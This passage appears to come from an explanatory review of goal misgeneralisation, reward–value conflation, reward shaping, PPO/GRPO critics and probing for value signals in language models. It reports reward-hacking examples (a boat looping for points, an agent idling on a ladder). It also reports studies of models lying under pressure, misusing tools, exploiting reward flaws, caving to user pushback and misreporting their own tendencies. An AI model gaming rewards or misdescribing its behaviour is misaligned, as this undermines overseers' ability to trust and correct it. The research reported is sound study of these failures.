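If several features accompany the reward, it would help to know in advance which one the agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents learned one target, such as a red cross, and others learned two in succession. The researchers then let each agent choose between every pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. They could use a single score for each object to predict which one the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among these objects, although their training never required them to have any.

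Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. Both projects used convolutional networks, so the type of network alone doesn't determine which feature matters more.

What an agent learned first also affected what it learned later. Brown and Young model this with a rule inspired by Rescorla's work on animal learning. In a simplified version, an object's value $v$ is the sum of its features' weights, and training on a goal with two features raises both weights until $v$ reaches a fixed level $c$:

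$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{c - v}{2} \quad \text{for each feature } i \text{ of the goal}$$

Suppose $c = 2$ and all weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 1 each. A red diamond is then already worth 1, so training on red diamonds adds only 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "diamond":

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
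| After further training on red diamonds | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

This agent would lean towards a blue cross over a blue diamond, even though its most recent training was on diamonds. The value it had already learned for "red" partly blocked it from learning to value "diamond". The trained agents showed all three effects: old values persisted, shared features grew stronger, and those shared features limited what the agents learned about new ones.

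The full model also lets some features gain weight faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on a single target, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. But a version that left out training order did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent once, with the same actor-critic algorithm, and have not tested agents that choose by comparing action values.

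### Is it only too little variety?

One could object that all these agents misgeneralized simply because their training was too uniform, and the CoinRun results support this well. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin far more reliably. In the maze, widening the region where the cheese could appear also helped, although the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

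But the original training already had 100,000 different levels. They varied in everything except the position of the coin, so more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Designers need to vary the particular feature that could mislead the agent, which they or some automatic method must first find.

They also need to vary it often enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that rare exceptions may not be enough to correct an agent. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training could end within 0.01 of the best possible return without changing this behaviour.

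In their own maze experiments, ordinary training kept producing agents that headed for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in around 10 per cent of levels. The threshold was also around 10 per cent in a new version of keys and chests. When a dish always accompanied the cheese instead, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training more on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that has learned to seek the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so this method trains it more on the exceptions without anyone having to identify the misleading feature. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable falls at most 0.01 short of the best return on any mix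 of these levels. In the corner mazes, the regret-based methods worked even when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1 per cent of levels.

These methods worked less well when exceptional levels were even rarer, because most of them could only repeat or modify exceptional levels they had already come across. They also need a good estimate of the best possible return. In the keys-and-chests task, a method that estimated it from the agent's own best scores did worse than ordinary training. The reward also has to be correct in the exceptional levels, which designers are least likely to have thought about.

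Other remedies use information from outside the original training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used *CoinRun* to test ACE, a proprietary method developed at Aligned AI, a company where some of them worked. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and ACE produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. They tested one agent that pursued both hypotheses and another that pursued whichever one a person picked.

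| CoinRun agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, choosing at random whether to jump | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one choice by a person | 71.7% |

An agent that ignores the coin still hits it more than half the time, so hitting it 59 per cent of the time does not show that ordinary training taught the agent to seek it. The ACE results are a real improvement, but no one outside the company can easily check how the method works.

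In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed records of a maze agent's behaviour to GPT-4. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. They then trained the agent further using a reward model built from GPT-4's preferences. This improved generalization for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region they tried, but not when the cheese was always in the same spot.

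The objection is therefore largely right about these games, but the problem still isn't easy. In a complex environment, many features occur alongside the reward, and someone has to identify which ones matter before the agent meets a situation where they no longer occur together.

### When a means becomes an end

Variety does not help if the reward itself is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats a wrongly specified reward and goal misgeneralization as separate failures, but notes that both can happen at once. Human feedback can lead to a wrongly specified reward because people often approve of something for what it leads to, so their approval can reflect its value rather than its immediate reward.

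*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly concludes she likes them will cook more vegetables, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

They show how much harm such a mistake can do in an environment with three states, which can be pictured as a coffee robot's job. While the robot waits, it gets a reward of 0, and a customer has a 1 per cent chance of arriving at each step. When one arrives, the robot grinds beans, which is noisy and gives a reward of −1. It can then keep grinding or serve the coffee, which gives a reward of 100 and sends it back to waiting. A full round takes 102 steps on average, so a robot that serves every customer earns $(100 - 1)/102 \approx 0.97$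 per step.

Now suppose the designers train the robot on a reward that gives 5 for grinding and is otherwise correct:

| Policy | True reward per step | Training reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Grind, then serve | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Grind forever | −1 | 5 |

The robot learns to grind forever, the worst possible policy, even though serving coffee still earns 20 times as much training reward as grinding. Serving means a long wait before the next reward, while the robot can grind without a break. Any training reward above about 0.99 for grinding would have the same effect.

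Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation of reward and value, and define it as training on a blend, $\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$, up to a change of scale or a constant. Here $V$ is the expected reward above the long-run average under the best policy. Relative to the waiting state, grinding has a value of about 97, because coffee is about to follow. With $\beta = 0.03$, the reward for grinding becomes $0.97 \times (-1) + 0.03 \times 97 \approx 1.9$, so even a 3 per cent blend makes the robot grind forever. They prove that any fixed $\beta$ above zero has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

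Here the training reward favours grinding, so more experience would only confirm that grinding earns more reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

A common way to learn a reward from people is to show them pairs of short clips and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also add the value of the state where each clip ends, much as an $n$-step return does. If the robot is grinding at the end of one clip and still waiting at the end of the other, a person who cares only about coffee will prefer the first. The standard method then assigns reward to grinding itself.

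If the clips are single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states, then with enough data the learned reward provably equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$). With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

The proof assumes that people judge each clip as if the robot will do the best thing afterwards. Someone who had watched the robot grind for an hour would probably stop approving of it, so continued feedback might correct the mistake. But there is some evidence of the problem in practice. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the learned reward was high when the agent climbed. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder and never went on. Marklund and colleagues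 acknowledge that the exact blend in the definition is unlikely to hold in a case like this, and they leave a more realistic definition to future work.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers make similar mistakes when they add rewards for progress, which they usually do because the real reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from it. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal and learned to circle the goal without arriving. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

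In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward progress without creating such loops. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the coffee robot's potentials are 0 for waiting, 97 for grinding and 99 for serving, close to the true values. Without discounting, it gets a bonus of 97 when it starts grinding and 2 when it moves to serving, then loses 99 when it goes back to waiting, so the bonuses for a full round add up to 0. If the robot keeps grinding, its potential doesn't change, so it gets no further bonus and loses 1 at every step. The bicycle would likewise lose as much for moving away from the goal as it gained for moving closer.

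The discounted bonuses over an episode add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ if the potential is 0 at the end. This sum depends only on where the agent starts, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best.

If the designer uses the value function itself as the potential, the shaped reward has exactly the form of the TD error. If the values are those of the best policy, the best action earns 0 on average and every other action earns less. Feedback that measures how good an action was compared with the best one available is therefore safe to use as a reward. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues that makes this point, but the study also found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated these differences.

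By contrast, the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's method doesn't have to be accurate. A poor guess can slow learning, but the bonuses still cancel. People's judgements of progress could therefore serve as the potential, as long as the reward for the goal itself comes from somewhere else.

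## Where are the learned values in a language model, and do they match what it says?

Rewards for progress would be especially useful in training language models, because the real reward usually comes only when the answer is finished. A model might write thousands of words of reasoning about a maths problem and then receive a 1 if its final answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then has to assign credit or blame to different parts of the reasoning, which it can do with or without learned values.

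### Spreading one reward over a whole answer

Reinforcement learning treats a language model's writing as a series of actions. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains this policy with a critic that scores each partial answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and there is no discounting, the right score is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe how PPO turns these scores into credit. Each token's TD error is the reward, if any, plus the change in the critic's score. The token's advantage is the sum of the TD errors from that token on, with weights that shrink by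 a factor of $\lambda$ at each step:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The advantage trains the policy the same way the TD error trained the rat's actor, but PPO limits how much one round of training can change each probability.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

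Suppose a wrong answer has four steps, and the only mistake is in step 2. Before step 1, the critic scores the model's chances at 0.5. Treating each step as a single action and setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives these numbers:

| Step | Critic's score afterwards | TD error | PPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.21 | −1 |
| 2 (the mistake) | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.43 | −1 |
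| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| 4 (wrong answer, reward 0) | – | −0.1 | −0.10 | −1 |

The critic locates the fault at step 2, while GRPO penalises all four steps equally. The model can still learn through GRPO over many samples. A harmless opening appears in both right and wrong answers, so its credits and penalties cancel, while the mistake appears mostly in wrong answers and is penalised overall. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. If it solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 96 per cent of groups of four will contain only wrong answers.

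The group average and the critic's score both act as a baseline, which training subtracts from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this makes updates less noisy without biasing them. When $\lambda$ is below 1, PPO also uses the critic's later scores partly in place of the outcome, so a bad critic can push the policy in the wrong direction.

### Why critics failed on long answers

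Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found that plain PPO failed when they trained a model to reason at length about maths. The model's answers quickly became much shorter and its test scores fell. They traced the failure to two problems with the critic.

Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Such a network tends to give unfinished answers low scores, especially near the beginning. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 throughout, but the critic's scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 as the answer gets longer. Each step then has a TD error of 0.1, although the chance of success hasn't changed. With $\lambda = 1$, the first step has an advantage of 0.3 and the third only 0.1. Training therefore favours early tokens, and the model learns to write shorter answers.

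The usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ causes the other problem. A reward at the end of an answer reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and a token 1,000 places earlier with a weight of practically zero. The critic therefore learns its scores for early tokens almost entirely from its own scores for later ones, so errors build up as they do in any long chain of bootstrapped estimates.

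Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy until it predicts their outcomes well. During main training, the critic uses $\lambda = 1$, while the policy's advantages still use a smaller $\lambda$. These two changes raised PPO's score from 5.6 to 49.0 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Tests that removed one change at a time indicated that both were essential.

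With $\lambda = 1$, the critic learns from final outcomes, so it is a Monte Carlo learner. The fix worked by removing bootstrapping from the critic's training. TD errors are still used, but only to assign credit to the policy's tokens.

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ would be 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The training signal therefore depends more on the actual reward when answers are long, and is less noisy when they are short because $\lambda$ is smaller. The method also gives every token the same weight in training, regardless of answer length, and trains the model to imitate its own correct answers.

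VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, against 5 for plain PPO. It scored about 10 points higher than DAPO, the best earlier method without a critic, which started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The critic may not account for all of the gain, because VAPO also uses several techniques from critic-free methods, including GRPO's practice of sampling a group of answers to each problem.

These results show that a critic can work on long reasoning, but they don't show that developers use one for the leading models of 2026. Seven months after *VAPO* appeared, Sutskever still said value functions had no prominent role in current AI.

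### Only the policy writes

A deployed language model, like any trained actor, can act without its critic, and a model trained with GRPO never had one. A developer could keep a critic to rank several drafts, but deployed models usually run without one, so any motivation they have must lie in the policy.

A critic may still leave traces in a language model if the two share a network. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play tic-tac-toe using a critic that was a small addition on top of the language model. The critic could be removed after training, but learning to predict value may have changed the network beneath it.

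There is also a theoretical reason to look for values in the policy itself. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, point out that an ideal softmax policy satisfies

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}$$

where $V$ is a "soft" value that takes the policy's randomness into account. Anyone who knows the temperature can then recover the gaps between action values from the policy's probabilities. The softmax rat with $\tau = 0.5$ went left 88.1 per cent of the time and right 11.9 per cent. The logarithm of their ratio is 2, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 1, the difference between its stored values of 4 and 3.

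Real language models are far from this ideal. A model may give a word a high probability because people often write it, regardless of the reward that follows. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the formula only as a reason to search inside the network. To find a signal there, researchers need to decode it, which means predicting a quantity such as expected reward from the network's activity, and also to alter that activity and see whether the model behaves differently.

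### A signal that resembles the TD error

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on a deterministic text version of the two-step task. The first choice brought no reward, and the second brought a fixed reward that depended on the path. Each run had 30 rounds, and the choices in the first seven were random. The 70B model often found the best path, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. A Q-learning model described the 70B model's choices better than a model that considered only the next reward or one that repeated earlier actions.

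The team examined Llama's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild that activity from a small number of active features. These features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. One feature, a little before the middle of Llama's 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's TD errors. Like those errors, it jumped when a reward or a move was unexpected.

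Switching off this TD-like feature made Llama play worse and made its choices look less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least related to TD errors did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Pushing the TD-like feature strongly negative also weakened the value-like signals in later layers. The signal was therefore decoded from Llama, and altering it changed Llama's behaviour.

The rewards in this experiment were numbers in the prompt, and Llama's parameters stayed fixed. The feature therefore helped the model learn within one conversation, but it doesn't show what earlier training had taught the model to favour.

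A signal like this may not concern the model's own rewards. In another experiment, Llama was given the moves of a Q-learning agent crossing a grid and predicted the next one. Features in Llama tracked that agent's values, and switching off four TD-like features made the predictions worse. TD-like features also appeared when Llama was only learning which item follows which, with no reward, much as dopamine in animals can track predictions about neutral cues.

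### Neurons that predict success

Xu and colleagues looked for signs that a language model anticipates whether it will answer correctly. They used TD learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, to train a small network, called a probe, to predict success from the model's internal activity. When they kept only the probe's most important inputs, fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer predicted success about as well as the whole layer. They call these neurons value neurons.

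Before the model starts writing, its value neurons predict only modestly well whether it will succeed. Given one problem that the model will solve and one that it won't, they rank the pair correctly 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four small models and two tests. Question length alone achieves 62 per cent, and for one of the models it did better than the neurons on both tests. When the models were asked how confident they were, their answers achieved only 52 per cent, barely better than chance. These models contained some information about whether they would succeed that mostly didn't show up in what they said. By the end of an answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80 per cent.

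The team also altered the value neurons. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they set the top 1 per cent in a single layer to zero and tested the model on maths problems.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy, averaged over four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons chosen by a standard measure of importance (Wanda) | 65.8% |

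In one layer, removing the value neurons reduced accuracy to 1.2 per cent. In another, it greatly reduced accuracy on reasoning but had little effect on two tests of factual recall. The neurons clearly matter, but this is weak evidence that they matter because they represent value. Reasoning takes many steps, so general damage could also hurt it more than recall. If the damage ruined 1 per cent of steps, a one-step answer would be unaffected 99 per cent of the time, but a 100-step answer only 37 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that simply have very large activations.

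Setting the neurons to zero may have removed something the model needed to do maths at all. A better test of motivation would be to change the predicted value of one approach slightly and see whether the model switched to another.

The same paper describes "dopamine neurons", whose activity a probe can use to predict the TD error of each paragraph in the model's answer. To estimate a paragraph's true TD error, the researchers had the model finish its answer many times from the point before the paragraph and many times from the point after it, then compared the success rates. In one example, one such neuron's activity rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made a logical mistake.

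These signals also helped a search program choose between drafts. For each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and the program kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. Accuracy averaged 72.3 per cent over three models, compared with 66.1 per cent for picking at random. Because the search program made the choice, the result doesn't show that the models use the signal when they write on their own. Xu and colleagues did not alter the dopamine neurons in these tests, but they found that zeroing value neurons in earlier layers made the TD error harder to read from later layers.

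### Working out the best choice and making another

A model can put a strategy into words and then do something else. Schmied and colleagues measured how often this happens in a game with several buttons, each of which pays a random reward around its own fixed average. A good player has to press the buttons that have paid well while still trying the others. A standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score and presses the highest:

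$$\text{score} = \text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of the current turn and $n$ is how many times the player has pressed that button. A button the player has never pressed has an infinite score, so the player must try it.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 games of 50 turns each. In 87 per cent of turns, its calculations gave the highest score to the right button. Yet even after correct calculations, it often made the greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper reports that 58 per cent of choices were greedy and 21 per cent were best, though its introduction gives the greedy share as 64 per cent.

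In one answer that helps explain what went wrong, the model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores. It then concluded that green, which it had already pressed seven times, had the highest score, and pressed green. Its action matched its conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted its calculations. "Knowing" here means writing the correct numbers, which doesn't require understanding how to use them.

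The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own reasoning and the rewards it led to. After training, both came closer to the reward an ideal player would earn, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried more of the buttons. A bonus for pressing a new button raised the share it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. At tic-tac-toe, the same model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. According to the abstract, training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but the researchers don't report repeating the UCB test after training.

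*PaperGuide* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, using a similar game with three buttons. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained to read scientific papers acted on its reasoning 50.3 per cent of the time when that reasoning was correct, compared with 41.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. But the agent reasoned correctly in only 16.5 per cent of turns, so it acted on correct reasoning in about one turn in twelve.

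Larger models show the gap too. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that it was the main source of error for every strong system in its benchmark, including a reasoning model. The paper divides the gap into failures to combine facts, distraction by irrelevant cues, and bad choices of what to do next. On simulated household tasks, one fast model understood its situation almost perfectly but scored 16 points higher when told the next sub-goal. No amount of extra factual information helped as much.

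### Do models know what they will do?

The UCB test compares a model's calculations with its next action. Another approach is to ask models how they tend to behave and then observe what they do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves* with 12 set-ups of nine language models and nine evaluations of behaviour, including lying under pressure, misusing tools and exploiting flaws in a task's reward. For each situation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour and asked it to predict that rate. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean no relation.

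| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its report about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its report about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

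A model's answers about itself therefore contained little that was specific to it. In one evaluation, a user pushed back after a model gave a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, but how often it gave in varied by subject. Models generally predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents as a whole, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In some of the evaluations, models behaved very differently from one another, so information specific to each model could have helped it predict its own behaviour. Leading models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than small ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Four models trained on records of their own behaviour got better at narrow predictions, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour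 before training.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from text what AI assistants are like, and that their training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies. A tendency to yield a third of the time is a pattern across many conversations, and the model may not represent it in any single one. By the same reasoning, a habit that training reinforced could shape a model's behaviour without the model being able to report it.

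*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more positive result. Models rated their motivation for various tasks, and in separate sessions they chose between two tasks and carried one out. The larger the difference between the ratings, the more likely a model was to choose the task it had rated higher. This could reflect self-knowledge, or models could share a view of which tasks are appealing that shapes both their ratings and their choices. Testing whether one model's ratings predict another's choices equally well would help distinguish these explanations.

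Models can also state consistent preferences without acting on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to work out each model's ranking of the outcomes. The rankings predicted further choices of the same kind with 94.4 per cent accuracy, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. A preference that motivates a model should also affect what it does when the outcome depends on its work.

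How well a model's stated values match its choices also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 24 models with their choices in particular situations. When models could decline to state a preference, the preferences they did state matched their forced choices much better. When they could also decline to choose, they declined so often that the match fell to around zero or below. Some apparent contradictions may therefore come from forcing a model to choose when it has no settled preference. Reminding models of their stated values beforehand did not reliably make their choices match.

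### Skill, self-report or conflict

Suppose a model says it will try every button before settling on one, but then keeps pressing the green one. It may have been unable to carry out its plan. Its statement may have been a guess about how a good assistant behaves, with no bearing on what it would do. Or it may have been disposed to follow the plan but more strongly disposed to repeat whatever had already been rewarded. All three explanations fit this behaviour, so we need further tests to tell them apart.

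If the model lacks skill, help with the task should close the gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that can write out the correct algorithm for a problem but make mistakes when they follow it. Running the algorithm in an ordinary program avoids these mistakes. In Schmied and colleagues' game, making Gemma2 27B press every button once at the start brought it close to the UCB player. The model seems to have been fairly good at using information about the buttons but bad at gathering it.

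Lack of skill is a less likely explanation when the right action is easy. A model that has given a correct answer only has to repeat it when a user objects, so if it gives in after predicting that it never would, the prediction was wrong. The model may have lacked knowledge of its tendency or misreported it. Blandfort and Pawar asked models questions in ways that made admitting bad behaviour less incriminating. This didn't generally reveal hidden knowledge, but they say their tests can't fully separate ignorance from misreporting.

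*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers to questions and uses those preferences to predict how the models play the last round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the model would get for itself. Poor planning can't explain these errors, but other weaknesses might, or the model may weigh money differently when it is playing.

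One way to look for a conflict is to strengthen a competing tendency while keeping the relevant facts in the prompt. Schmied and colleagues filled the prompt with up to 100 repetitions of one button press. The smallest Gemma2 model then copied the repeated action up to 96 per cent of the time, even when the prompt showed that another button had paid more. The 27-billion model copied it only 14 per cent of the time, but tended to make the greedy choice instead. Training the smallest model on reward cut its copying from 70 to 35 per cent when there were few repetitions, but it still copied heavily when there were many. The researchers think the copying comes from learning to predict text, because text often repeats itself. If so, text prediction and reward training gave the model conflicting tendencies.

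The promise-keeping test on o3 fits the same pattern, because the model was equally able to keep its promise whatever it believed about the grader.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tries to measure models' beliefs separately from the values they place on actions. As models moved through small grid worlds, the researchers estimated what the models believed about their surroundings, using both their statements and their internal activity. They also inferred from the models' choices how much each action was worth to them. The models sometimes failed even though they had the information they needed, but these measurements can't determine the cause of each failure.

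The researchers also gave a model a piece of reasoning from a different decision and made it act at once. Its action matched that reasoning, so the written text influenced the choice and didn't just describe it. Editing the model's internal activity while it reasoned gave them only limited control over the action. In a Q-learning agent, by contrast, changing a single stored value can reliably reverse a choice.
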